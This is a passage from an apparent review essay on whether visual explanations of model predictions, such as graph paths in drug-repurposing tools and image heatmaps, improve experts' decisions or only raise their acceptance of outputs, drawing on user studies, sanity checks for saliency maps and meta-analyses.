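All 12 participants said afterwards that they had consulted their own knowledge first. Nine said that even when this was enough to decide, they still looked at the explanation to confirm their decision and judge the explanation's quality. When they did not know the drug or the disease, they checked whether the explanation made biomedical sense. Five saw a direct path, from the disease to a protein to the drug, as strong evidence.

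Node lists gave participants nothing of this kind to examine. Two participants looked for names that appeared among both the drug's neighbours and the disease's, and one of them called finding anything useful this way "extremely painful". Others used the lists as background reading. One physician checked whether the symptoms and pathways near the drug were related to the disease, and relied on his own training to connect them.

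Wang and colleagues call this reshaping. When a display is too far from the way experts think, the experts add what is missing until it looks like an explanation they would give. This is a problem for anyone who wants a faithful explanation to reach the user, because a participant who supplies the missing links may end up judging a mechanism the model never used. The low confidence ratings for node lists suggest that participants had some sense of this.

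Three participants also changed their opinion of the displays during the experiment. One said during the tutorial that the subgraph was "so much better than others", but after the 16 judgments said that the paths had given all the information needed, more directly, and that the subgraph was just nicer to look at. Wang and colleagues conclude that experts can give misleading feedback about an explanation before they have made decisions with it. Designers therefore cannot find the explanation that matches how experts reason simply by asking them which picture they like.

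The paths also didn't fully match how experts reason. One former pharmacist was used to thinking about the drug and the disease at once, to see "how they met in the middle", and at first found it confusing to read a path from one end to the other. Five participants found the displays too abstract and wanted more biomedical detail about the points and lines. One of them accepted that a shared pathway could be strong evidence, but wanted to know exactly how the protein was involved.

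### One experiment, reported twice

The TxGNN paper seems to independently confirm this. Huang and colleagues report that, compared with predictions alone, explanations raised experts' accuracy by 46%, from 0.542 to 0.792, and their confidence by 49%. Both percentages are relative increases.

Those two averages are identical to DrugExplorer's, and so are many other details. Both papers describe 12 participants, seven men and five women, with an average age of 34.25. In both, the physicians are P4 and P7 to P10, and the former pharmacists are P5 and P6. Both report average times of 58.308 and 18.358 seconds. A second experiment might produce the same accuracy by chance, because 48 judgments allow only 49 possible scores, but it would be very unlikely to reproduce two average times to the thousandth of a second. The session lengths are also consistent, since Wang and colleagues give 40 minutes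 for the judgments and 25 for an interview, and Huang and colleagues give about 65 in total.

Huang and colleagues almost certainly report the same experiment as the DrugExplorer paper, although they call that paper an earlier pilot and never say outright that the data are the same. They give the size of their comparison as 192 trials, which is 12 participants times 16 pairs. If the data are DrugExplorer's, those trials cover all four conditions, and the comparison of paths with predictions alone used only half of them, 48 judgments on each side. Counting the two papers separately, or treating 192 as the sample size for the headline result, would make the evidence seem much stronger than it is.

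The second paper adds some statistics. The p-value for the accuracy gain is 0.0443, which is only just significant. A 95% confidence interval centred on the 25-point gain would run from just above zero to almost 50 points, so the data fit anything from a negligible benefit to a very large one. If the variation between people had stayed the same, one more wrong answer with paths would probably have pushed the p-value above 0.05.

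Huang and colleagues also asked participants for ratings at the end of the session. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the predictions with explanations were valuable. Eight disagreed with relying on predictions without explanations (the paper gives this as 75%, though eight out of 12 is 67%). One item asked whether they would be willing to follow up on a prediction, which is very close to what an expert has to decide in discovery work. But participants answered it about the tool in general, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have followed up the right predictions.

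### Agreeing with everything would have scored 75%

Twelve of the model's 16 proposals were correct, so a participant who accepted all of them would have scored 75%. Across all four conditions, participants gave 122 right answers out of 192, or about 64%.

How a single condition compares with accepting every pair depends on how many wrong pairs it contained. If the counterbalancing spread them evenly, each condition had 36 judgments of correct pairs and 12 of wrong ones, so participants who accepted everything would have scored 36. Participants scored 38 with paths, the best result in the experiment and two more than accepting everything would have scored. If only ten of the wrong pairs fell in the path condition, accepting everything would also have scored 38.

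Paths brought a large improvement over predictions alone, so it would be unfair to call them useless. With only 26 right answers, participants in the prediction-only group must have rejected at least ten of the 36 correct pairs, and probably more, which means they under-relied on the model. It is unclear whether the paths helped participants tell correct proposals from wrong ones or only made them more willing to accept proposals.

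Participants could have scored 38 by accepting all 36 correct pairs and rejecting just two of the 12 wrong ones, or by accepting 28 correct pairs and rejecting ten wrong ones. The table shows both possibilities next to one possible breakdown of the prediction-only score. Its last rows apply the same acceptance rates to an invented list of 100 discovery candidates, ten of them true.

| | Prediction-only, one possible breakdown | Paths, if people accepted nearly everything | Paths, if people discriminated |
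|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs accepted | 20 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| Wrong pairs rejected | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Right answers | 26 of 48 | 38 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 83% | 17% |
| True candidates sent to the laboratory | 5.6 | 10 | 7.8 |
| False candidates sent to the laboratory | 45 | 75 | 15 |
| Share of tests that succeed | 11% | 12% | 34% |

In the middle column, paths lead to nearly twice as many discoveries as the prediction alone, but the laboratory runs about 85 tests to get them, and each success takes nearly as many tests as it does with the prediction alone. In the last column, a success takes about three tests instead of nine. A research manager would pay a good deal for the tool in the last column and very little for the one in the middle column, yet both would have produced the published accuracy figure.

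Even the middle column contains a hint of discrimination, because the only two rejections both fall on wrong pairs. But two rejections scattered at random among the 48 would both hit wrong pairs about 6% of the time, so this could easily be luck. In the last column participants reject 18 pairs and ten of those are wrong. Random rejection would do that well only about three times in 10,000. (Both calculations treat the 48 judgments as independent, which makes the patterns look a little more conclusive than they are.)

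A breakdown of accuracy by correct and wrong pairs would settle which column is closer to the truth, but neither paper gives one in its main text. The TxGNN paper partly divides confidence this way, reporting that participants were significantly more confident about the model's correct predictions when they saw explanations (t(11) = 3.64, p < 0.01). Without the matching figure for wrong predictions, this doesn't help much, because an explanation that made people more confident about everything would produce the same result. Each participant also saw, on average, one wrong pair with paths, so that figure would have been very noisy.

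The interviews suggest that participants were discriminating in what they accepted. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of blind trust, and participants gave sensible reasons for finding some kinds of path less convincing than others. The scores also suggest scepticism, since people inclined to agree with everything would have done better overall. However, the interview evidence is mostly participants' own accounts of how they decided, and someone can sincerely describe careful reasoning after accepting most of what she saw.

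The worked examples in the two papers mostly show paths being used to support predictions. In the zolpidem case, the path gave a reason to take an unlikely candidate seriously. It will have saved a true lead that an expert would have thrown out if the drug works, or made a false lead sound reasonable if it doesn't. Huang and colleagues work through two more rare diseases in the same way and find medical evidence that agrees with the path each time. In none of the three examples did the path lead them to reject a prediction.

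DrugExplorer's example comes closer to showing how a path could expose a bad candidate. Wang and colleagues examined two groups of drugs that the model proposed for Alzheimer's disease. The diabetes drugs had short, direct paths. Repaglinide, for instance, acts on a protein with a known link to Alzheimer's. The other group, which the paper labels anticholinergic drugs, had only roundabout connections, and some studies suggest that such drugs are unsuitable for Alzheimer's patients. An expert could have taken the roundabout paths as a warning, and Wang and colleagues say the example shows how people can catch inaccurate predictions. But they also read the same paths as consistent with reported links between Alzheimer's and Parkinson's drugs. When the same paths fit opposite conclusions, a user's prior opinion may decide which one she draws.

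This evidence makes it reasonably likely that paths improved experts' scores over bare predictions, but doesn't show whether paths helped experts tell correct proposals from wrong ones. The uncertainty is greatest for wrong proposals, because all 48 judgments of them in the experiment concern the same four drug-disease pairs, and a different four might have been much easier or harder to catch.

### What else could explain the advantage of paths

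Even if paths did improve discrimination, that would not show that they helped because they match expert reasoning. A path shows how the drug and the disease connect, while a node list shows only what surrounds each. Participants may have done better with paths because paths contained the information they needed, and people who reason quite differently might have benefited as much. The comparison with subgraphs is fairer in this respect because subgraphs also contain connections, and the difference in accuracy there was not significant.

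A placebo explanation would help to separate these possibilities. The researchers could show some participants paths that look just as tidy but played no part in the prediction. If those participants accepted as many wrong proposals as people with real paths, and scored as well overall, the benefit would come from the appearance of a mechanism rather than its content. Such placebos would be easy to make. The network behind TxGNN has 123,527 points and about eight million lines, or roughly 65 lines per point, so a short chain probably connects almost any drug to almost any disease. The existence of a path is therefore little reassurance by itself, and an expert has to judge whether its links make biological sense.

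Researchers could test the matching idea more directly by comparing experts who reason in different ways. If people who reason forwards from the drug did best with one layout, and people who work from both ends, like the former pharmacist, did best with another, the result would be hard to explain by information content alone. DrugExplorer's participants were too few and too similar in their approach for this comparison.

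In a student thesis, Zwart reorganised the knowledge graph behind a drug-repurposing system to follow a new conceptual model of the field, then used questionnaires to compare the explanations before and after. The ratings did not change significantly. Zwart concluded that a better conceptual structure may not be enough unless designers also improve how the explanation is presented. Wang and colleagues also emphasise presentation. However, the lack of a significant change in questionnaire ratings is weak evidence about decisions.

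A more basic worry is that matching expert reasoning may hinder discovery. One of DrugExplorer's participants, a pain specialist who often prescribes drugs for unapproved uses, liked the tool because its explanations agreed with his own reasons for some of those prescriptions. He said he would first pick candidates whose explanations made biomedical sense, then verify the mechanism and check for adverse effects, then try the drug on patients who had not responded to standard treatment, and run a clinical trial if it seemed to work. His first step would exclude a drug that works through a mechanism nobody has recognised yet.

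The experiment could not have detected this drawback, because it needed pairs with known answers, and medical researchers probably understood at least part of the mechanisms behind the 12 correct ones. An explanation that matches existing knowledge makes that knowledge easier to apply, which should help with most candidates. But it may encourage experts to reject the few that would teach the field something new, and as the first section explained, no later stage corrects that mistake.

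### Later tools and what their makers tested

Designers of newer tools have applied the matching principle more extensively than they have tested it. Alnouri and colleagues began work on molIEreVIS with a workshop and regular meetings with drug-repurposing experts, and organised the screen around the order in which those experts work. They expected this order to make the tool feel intuitive and reduce mental effort.

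They also found that experts reason differently even within one company. Some of the intended users are laboratory biologists who know nothing about how the software computes its scores and mainly want to pick out promising candidates. Others are computational biologists who want to trace evidence through each stage of processing and report their findings to the laboratory biologists. A display that matches one group's reasoning could easily be too shallow or too detailed for the other, so the tool lets each user stop at the level of detail they need.

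Alnouri and colleagues also made some allowance for unfamiliar drugs. A "first-in-class" drug, which works in a way no earlier drug does, has little published research behind it, so a scoring system that counts publications will tend to rank it lower. Experts told them it would help to switch off a source of evidence, or adjust its weight, and see how the ranking changed. An expert who did this might keep a novel candidate that looked weak only because few people had studied it. That would ease the worry about matching, since she could question the score as well as compare it with what she already believes.

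Alnouri and colleagues evaluated the prototype by collecting qualitative feedback from people who assess such candidates in their work. These are the right participants, and their comments can show whether the tool makes sense to them and where it gets in the way, but not how many bad candidates they would have dropped with the tool or whether they would have dropped them anyway after reading the ranked list. So molIEreVIS is good evidence that the matching principle produces tools experts find useful, but whether those tools affect their decisions remains an open question.

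The evidence for molecules is weaker. Dhararag and Cashman's demonstration of MolExplain shows that its heatmap can agree with established chemistry, which is a kind of match, but it doesn't show that the heatmap would help a chemist choose better molecules.

In a 2021 survey, fifteen medicinal chemists chose between different heatmaps drawn over the atoms of molecules. Their choices measure preference, but a first preference can be far from what proves useful in the task, as it was for the DrugExplorer participant who first admired the subgraph. A chemist may also prefer the heatmap that highlights the atoms she would have highlighted herself. She would find that heatmap the most plausible whether or not it was faithful to the model, and it would be the least likely to alert her when the model was relying on something else. To find out whether the preferred heatmap also leads to better decisions,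 researchers would have to give chemists a mixture of good and bad predictions and record which ones they reject.

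## The view that explanations persuade more than they inform

DrugExplorer's participants could have reached their score with paths by judging the pairs well or by accepting nearly all of them. People who hold the second view expect that such gains usually come from accepting more pairs. They claim explanations make people more willing to accept a model's output whether it is right or wrong, so people grow more confident without getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the response criterion (c) falls and sensitivity (d′) stays the same.

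The view that explanations persuade more than they inform combines two claims that need different evidence. If people who see explanations still confuse right and wrong outputs, the explanations inform them poorly. To show that explanations also persuade, researchers have to find that people accept more outputs with an explanation than without one.

### Judging one explanation at a time

Kim and colleagues posted HIVE in 2021 and revised it in 2022. It consists of 19 studies with 50 participants each (950 people in total), recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The studies used photographs from CUB, a collection of bird species, and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects.

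The studies cover four explanation methods, all from 2021 or earlier. GradCAM makes a heatmap of the image regions that contributed to a trained classifier's score for a class. BagNet is itself a classifier that scores small regions of the image separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the evidence it used. ProtoPNet learns ten typical image patches for each bird species and compares parts of a new photograph with them. ProtoTree arranges such patches in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the patch is present.

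In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Kim and colleagues hid the class names, and they used birds because most people can't tell closely related species apart.

The last column of the table follows from the published averages.

| Photographs and method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ |
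|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| Objects, GradCAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| Objects, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

On average, participants accepted about 71% of the correct predictions and 60% of the wrong ones, so they could tell them apart a little. They were also slightly more confident about the correct predictions. But even the best d′ is about half that of the people without explanations in the earlier invented example. BagNet's heatmaps of everyday objects barely helped participants distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

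Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations incline people to believe a prediction. The data don't quite show this, because nobody did the task without explanations. Participants may have accepted most of the predictions because they assumed that a classifier good enough to study is usually right. The agreement task is therefore good evidence that these explanations informed people poorly, but only suggestive evidence that they persuaded anyone.

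### Choosing between four explanations

Kim and colleagues treat as their main test the distinction task described earlier, in which participants choose between four explained classifications. This makes participants decide which explanation is best, whereas someone shown only one can easily find something in its favour. Across the studies, participants picked the correct classification about 40% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

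That average combines two cases with very different results. When the model's first choice was the correct bird, participants picked it 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model's first choice was wrong, they found the correct bird only 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

For these two heatmap methods, participants also had to say which class they thought the model had chosen. On the birds that the model got wrong, GradCAM users identified its mistaken choice 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they found the correct species. So the heatmaps gave them a fair idea of what the model preferred and very little idea of whether it was right. (They weren't simply giving the same answer to both questions. If they had, and their other answers had fallen evenly across the remaining options, they would have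 found the correct species about 15% of the time.)

This matters for discovery because an expert already knows which candidate the model ranks first. A score of 71% on photographs that the model classified correctly is lower than the 100% she could have scored by taking the model's first choice.

Participants had particular trouble with ProtoTree. Its scores for the similarity of two patches barely correlated with participants' own ratings (0.06). Participants scored 86.5% on a separate test of whether they understood decision trees, so their difficulty was probably with the patches. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE treats patch-based methods unfairly. It argues that people answer unreliably when rating vague ideas such as similarity on a fine scale, that some patches make sense only alongside others, and that HIVE hides how strongly each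 patch matched. The last complaint has some merit, since Kim and colleagues simplified both ProtoPNet and ProtoTree after pilot studies in which participants found the full ProtoTree overwhelming. The objection doesn't affect the GradCAM results, which show the widest gap between the photographs the model got right and those it got wrong.

After participants had seen their scores, Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for self-driving cars. People may value explanations for reasons other than accuracy, such as holding someone to account. But if the aim is accuracy, giving up 10.9 points makes sense only if explanations help people correct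 about 11 more errors per hundred cases than they introduce, and HIVE's participants showed no sign of being able to do that.

### With an explanation and without one

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison that HIVE could not. The study recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering the law-school admission questions mentioned earlier. The advice came from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, which was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. People working alone had similar accuracy.

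Everyone who received advice saw the model's answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction, much like a heatmap over text. For the law questions, it was a short written argument, so those results are only indirect evidence about visual explanations.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the software also highlighted the words that supported the answer. The other two tasks also showed no significant gain from explanations. But Bansal and colleagues found that on the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. People agreed with the model more often in both cases. On the book reviews, however, accuracy when the model was wrong was 5% higher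 with the explanation than with the confidence score alone.

An overall score can hide this pattern. In a set of 50 reviews with 42 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, a one-point gain on the correct answers offsets a loss of about five points on the wrong ones. On a discovery list where one candidate in ten is true, the rate of true acceptances must rise nine points to offset a one-point rise in the rate of false acceptances, and each false acceptance leads to a failed experiment.

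Bansal and colleagues tried to solve the problem with better explanations. One of the researchers hand-picked a short, convincing phrase to highlight for each possible answer, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. That makes sense, because a convincing phrase in favour of a wrong answer is likely to mislead people.

They also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their final accuracy was no better. Someone who doubts the model's answer still has to find the right one. The result is consistent with Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the law questions, described earlier.

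Other experiments suggest that explanations don't inform, but give less support to the claim that they persuade. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared predictions with and without explanations on real datasets. People had some ability to tell when the model was right, and explanations didn't significantly change it. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people needed less evidence to say yes when they had a recommendation, whether or not an explanation came with it. If that is typical, most of the persuasion comes from the recommendation itself.

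There is limited direct evidence that explanations raise acceptance more than the prediction alone does. The effect appeared in two of the three tasks in Bansal's experiments, and in one of those two the explanation was a written argument.

### Why a wrong output can come with a convincing picture

Kim and colleagues explain their results by confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes. A chemist who has just read that a molecule is probably toxic will look for a reason in the highlighted atoms. She will often find one, because most molecules contain something that is toxic in another compound. She would have found support just as easily for a prediction that the molecule was safe. The distinction task was supposed to reduce this bias by having participants compare explanations for different answers, but they still did badly when the model was wrong, so confirmation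 bias can't be the only problem. The pictures may also have contained too little information about which answer was right.

People may also treat explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of evaluating each one on its content, as an experiment quoted in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) concluded. When the model was wrong, people in that experiment did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Asking users which design they prefer may therefore be a poor way to choose one.

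Other results suggest that the content of an explanation matters. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants studied a classifier's predictions and then tried to predict its decisions on new images. Participants who had trained with uninformative explanations did worse than those who had trained with none. If only the presence of an explanation mattered, uninformative ones shouldn't have confused people. He and colleagues showed participants random confidence scores, which made them accept fewer wrong answers, so an extra display doesn't always make people trust a model more.

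A third mechanism is specific to heatmaps. Some methods will highlight the bird in a photograph whatever the classifier has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this by erasing what a network had learned and generating the heatmap again. A viewer who sees the bird highlighted naturally concludes that the classifier relied on it, even when the heatmap is no evidence of that.

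One test of heatmap explanations replaced a network's weights, the numbers it adjusts during training, with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, until no trained weights remained. A heatmap that reflects what the network learned should degrade as this happens. Heatmaps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

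Some methods fell in between. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers, heatmaps from the integrated gradients method still showed the outline of a bird. The heatmaps had changed a great deal in which pixels they marked as counting for the prediction and which against it. But a person looking at them would see the bird and probably think nothing was wrong.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, so the network could only memorise its training images and had to guess on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. They also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model, and some looked strikingly similar. Viewers hope to see an outline of the object, so such a heatmap is highly plausible even though it reveals nothing about the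 model.

Later work weakens this result somewhat. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, Guided Backprop highlighted the object each network was trained to name and passed the test. Ordinary photographs may be a poor test because they contain one obvious object, which almost any method will highlight. But for the same reason, someone viewing an ordinary photograph can't tell from a highlighted bird whether the network used the bird or the method always highlights birds.

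Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a more recent kind of image classifier and reported that the heatmaps changed a lot when the weights did, as they should.

The sanity checks don't explain HIVE's results, though. GradCAM passed them, and HIVE's participants still accepted 67.2% of the wrong bird predictions that came with GradCAM heatmaps. Kim and colleagues also measured how well each heatmap covered the object in the photograph and found almost no correlation with participants' confidence. A heatmap in the expected place doesn't seem to have convinced these participants, though it may well reassure people in other settings.

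### Averages over many experiments

Three meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, estimate the size of the effect. All of them use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. A g of 0.1 would be half a percentage point in Bansal's beer task, where individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points, and about three percentage points in a study like HIVE, with standard deviations of around 30 points.

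Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, combined 11 comparisons between predictions with explanations and predictions alone. The average effect was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so they could not tell whether explanations helped. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, had far more data, with 7,706 participants in this comparison, and found an effect of 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. Explanations seem to help a little on average, but the effect was only 0.05, and not significant, in the experiments with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag reasonably suspects the true effect is smaller than 0.09.

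People with both a prediction and an explanation did much better than people working alone, by 0.59 in the earlier analysis and 0.52 in the later one. The prediction must account for most of that improvement.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with a model did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Whether the experiment included explanations made no significant difference. Which of the two was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the model, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the model was better, the combination did worse than the model alone (g = −0.54).

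These averages support the claim that explanations don't inform people much. They can't show whether explanations persuade, because they combine accuracy scores. An effect near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that they accepted more correct outputs and more wrong ones and the two changes cancelled out, as happened with Bansal's beer reviews.

The three analyses are also not fully independent, and they differ in what they count as an explanation. Haag reuses data from some of the articles in the earlier analysis. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score as a kind of explanation, whereas Haag counts it as part of the prediction-only condition. Bansal's comparison of explanations with confidence scores would therefore compare two kinds of explanation under Schemmer's definition, but would test explanations against predictions alone under Haag's.

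People who believe that explanations help when they match how experts reason may object that an average hides the good ones. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could be between −0.59 and 0.74, so some explanations could work well. Haag also suspects that the fit between the explanation and the task matters. But the effect didn't differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for methods that score parts of the input, including heatmaps, 0.07 for examples, and −0.02 for altered inputs.

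However, Haag also found that a few unusual results produced most of the variation. Removing five of them reduced the share of variation between results that chance could not explain from 50% to 15%. If good and bad matches were common among these experiments, the remaining results would probably differ more. The objection is stronger for experts using graph paths, because both analyses left out within-subject experiments such as DrugExplorer's.

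### What defenders of explanations can reply

Defenders can fairly point out that 40% is better than the 25% expected by chance. If a laboratory had to pick one candidate from each group of four, with one true candidate in each group, it would need an average of four tests per success when picking at random, but only two and a half at 40%. In HIVE, however, the advantage came mainly from cases where the model's first choice was already correct, and an expert could do better on those by testing that choice. The explanations would have to help the expert when the model is wrong, and in those cases participants scored between 26% and 32% on the birds.

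A better reply is that the participants were unsuitable because they knew little about birds, and most studies lasted between about seven and fourteen minutes. If a model predicted a species known for its wing markings but the heatmap highlighted the bird's feet, an ornithologist would know that something had gone wrong. HIVE couldn't have detected this ability even in an ornithologist, because it hid the species names. Kim and colleagues accept that an ideal evaluation would use bird experts choosing tools for their own work.

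The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives this reply some support. It describes an experiment that kept the design and the model's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better to follow it every time. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the advice. If so, a specialist may get more from an explanation than a crowdworker, although the experiment doesn't show that explanations caused the gain.

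Even experts can be misled, however. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomised study of clinicians making judgments within their profession, in which explanations failed to offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

Some recent experiments have had better results. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested visual explanations for a model that answers questions about documents. It reports that participants reliably told correct answers from wrong ones and could often work out the correct answer from the explanation alone. This is a counterexample to the view, but it may not generalize far. Someone who knows where to look in a document can read the answer there, but can't read from a drug's molecular structure whether it will cure a disease. The paper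 also claims that the explanations caused no blind trust, but this is based partly on participants saying they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong, which they might not do in practice.

He and colleagues also reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance by showing people a score for the quality of each explanation. The explanations needed this score to become informative, but the result shows that explanations don't inevitably lead people to accept more wrong outputs.

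HIVE's format is also still in use. *DisParQ* (2026) used it for a study in which 120 participants saw an image patch representing something the model had learned, then chose which of four regions in a new image the model would match with it. This task tests whether people can predict what a model does, so the results can't confirm or overturn HIVE's finding about how well people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

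Defenders can also argue that people sometimes need persuading. When a model is more accurate than its users, an explanation that made them agree with it more often would improve their accuracy. DrugExplorer's participants probably relied too little on the model when they saw only its predictions, so they had good reason to accept more of them.

If visual explanations lead experts to accept more candidates, the effect on discovery depends on how many the laboratory can test. If it tests every candidate the expert approves, it will make a few more discoveries and have many more failures, as in the earlier examples. If it can test only five, an explanation that makes all the candidates equally more convincing changes nothing, because the top five stay the same. But an explanation can do harm if it raises the expert's confidence in some false candidates more than in the true ones. Graph paths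 might do this for well-studied drugs, which have more known links to form a tidy path, so that a less familiar drug that works falls to sixth place and goes untested.

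## The view that most studies measure the wrong thing

The experiments behind the dispute over whether explanations inform experts or merely persuade them did not require anyone to choose what a laboratory would test. Supporters of a third view therefore consider both conclusions premature. They object that many studies measure how much people like or understand an explanation, not how well they decide with it. They also say that researchers rarely work out how good a decision could have been, and usually end their studies before finding out whether a rejected candidate would have succeeded.

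### Predicting the model and deciding for oneself

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a popular proxy task with an assisted decision in two experiments. In both, crowdworkers looked at 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated model judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In the proxy task, participants saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted what the model would decide. In the assisted decision, they saw the model's recommendation with an explanation and judged the meal themselves. The model judged 75% of the meals correctly.

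In one half of the session, each explanation was a set of four photographs of meals that the model classed as similar, and in the other half it was a list of the ingredients the model had recognised. The analysis covered 183 people in the proxy task and 65 who made decisions with explanations.

| | Example photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Accuracy in predicting the model | 64% | 64% |
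| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Assisted decision** | | |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

People who made real decisions preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they caught significantly more of the model's errors with the photographs. The question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the model was wrong had agreed with it. This over-reliance occurred in 37% of such cases with the photographs and 52% with the lists. If people judged 100 discovery candidates, ten of them true, at these rates, they would send about eight true candidates to the laboratory with either display, but 33 false ones with the photographs and 47 with the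 lists.

This is good evidence against choosing a display by asking its users, as is the case of the DrugExplorer participant who changed her mind about the subgraph. It is weaker evidence against proxy tasks. Accuracy in the proxy task did not show that the photographs would help people catch errors, but participants preferred the photographs. A designer who ran only the proxy task and followed that preference would have picked the better display, perhaps by luck. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal in preference is probably real, although it concerns only one pair of displays.

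The researchers suspect that the reversal comes from a difference in effort. Participants in the proxy task had to study the explanation to predict the model's answer, and they found the lists more tiring to use. In the assisted decision, people could skip the explanation and agree with the model. When 11 other people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention than they otherwise would. Designers who ask experts to talk through a prototype may therefore see people use it more carefully than they would in practice.

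The meal experiment is itself a proxy for discovery, because the answers were known and wrong answers had no consequences. Participants also had little knowledge of their own to contribute. Without the model, they scored 46% on a yes-or-no question, no better than guessing. They scored 68% with predictions alone and 74% with explanations. The gain from explanations was significant, but only 19 people saw predictions alone, and participants would have scored 75% by agreeing with every recommendation.

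### What people learn from a placebo

Researchers can also use placebo explanations, which contain no real information, to check whether ratings reflect usefulness. If people rate a placebo as highly as an informative explanation, their ratings are a poor guide to quality.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught crowdworkers two chess tactics. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles, and the software recommended the best move whenever they made a mistake. One group received only the recommendation. A second also received a placebo explanation, such as that the move was the most advantageous. A third also received an "actionable" explanation, which gives the learner something to reuse, such as that the move attacks the king and rook at once. Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help, and they scored higher for solving them quickly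 and in few moves.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, repeated the comparison with 189 people in three groups of 63. Participants had to choose the best age for people in invented cases to start claiming US Social Security benefits. Their error was the number of years between the age they chose and the best age.

| | No explanation | Placebo | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
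| Chess: average test score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Benefits: average test error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

For someone who solved a chess puzzle in the minimum two moves, those scores correspond to about 41, 48 and 30 seconds. In both experiments, people did significantly better with actionable explanations than with placebos (p = 0.024 and p = 0.0025). The advantage over no explanation was not significant for the chess scores or the benefits error (p = 0.07), though people with actionable explanations earned significantly larger bonuses in the benefits task. Comparing actionable explanations only with placebos would have made them look more useful than they were.

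After the chess test, participants rated the practice session, the software and the explanatory power of its messages, and none of the ratings differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.50, 0.85 and 0.21). But only 96 people answered the questionnaires, which is too few to show that the ratings were the same. Shymanski and colleagues also discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes, which could distort the comparison of chess scores if the explanations affected who finished.

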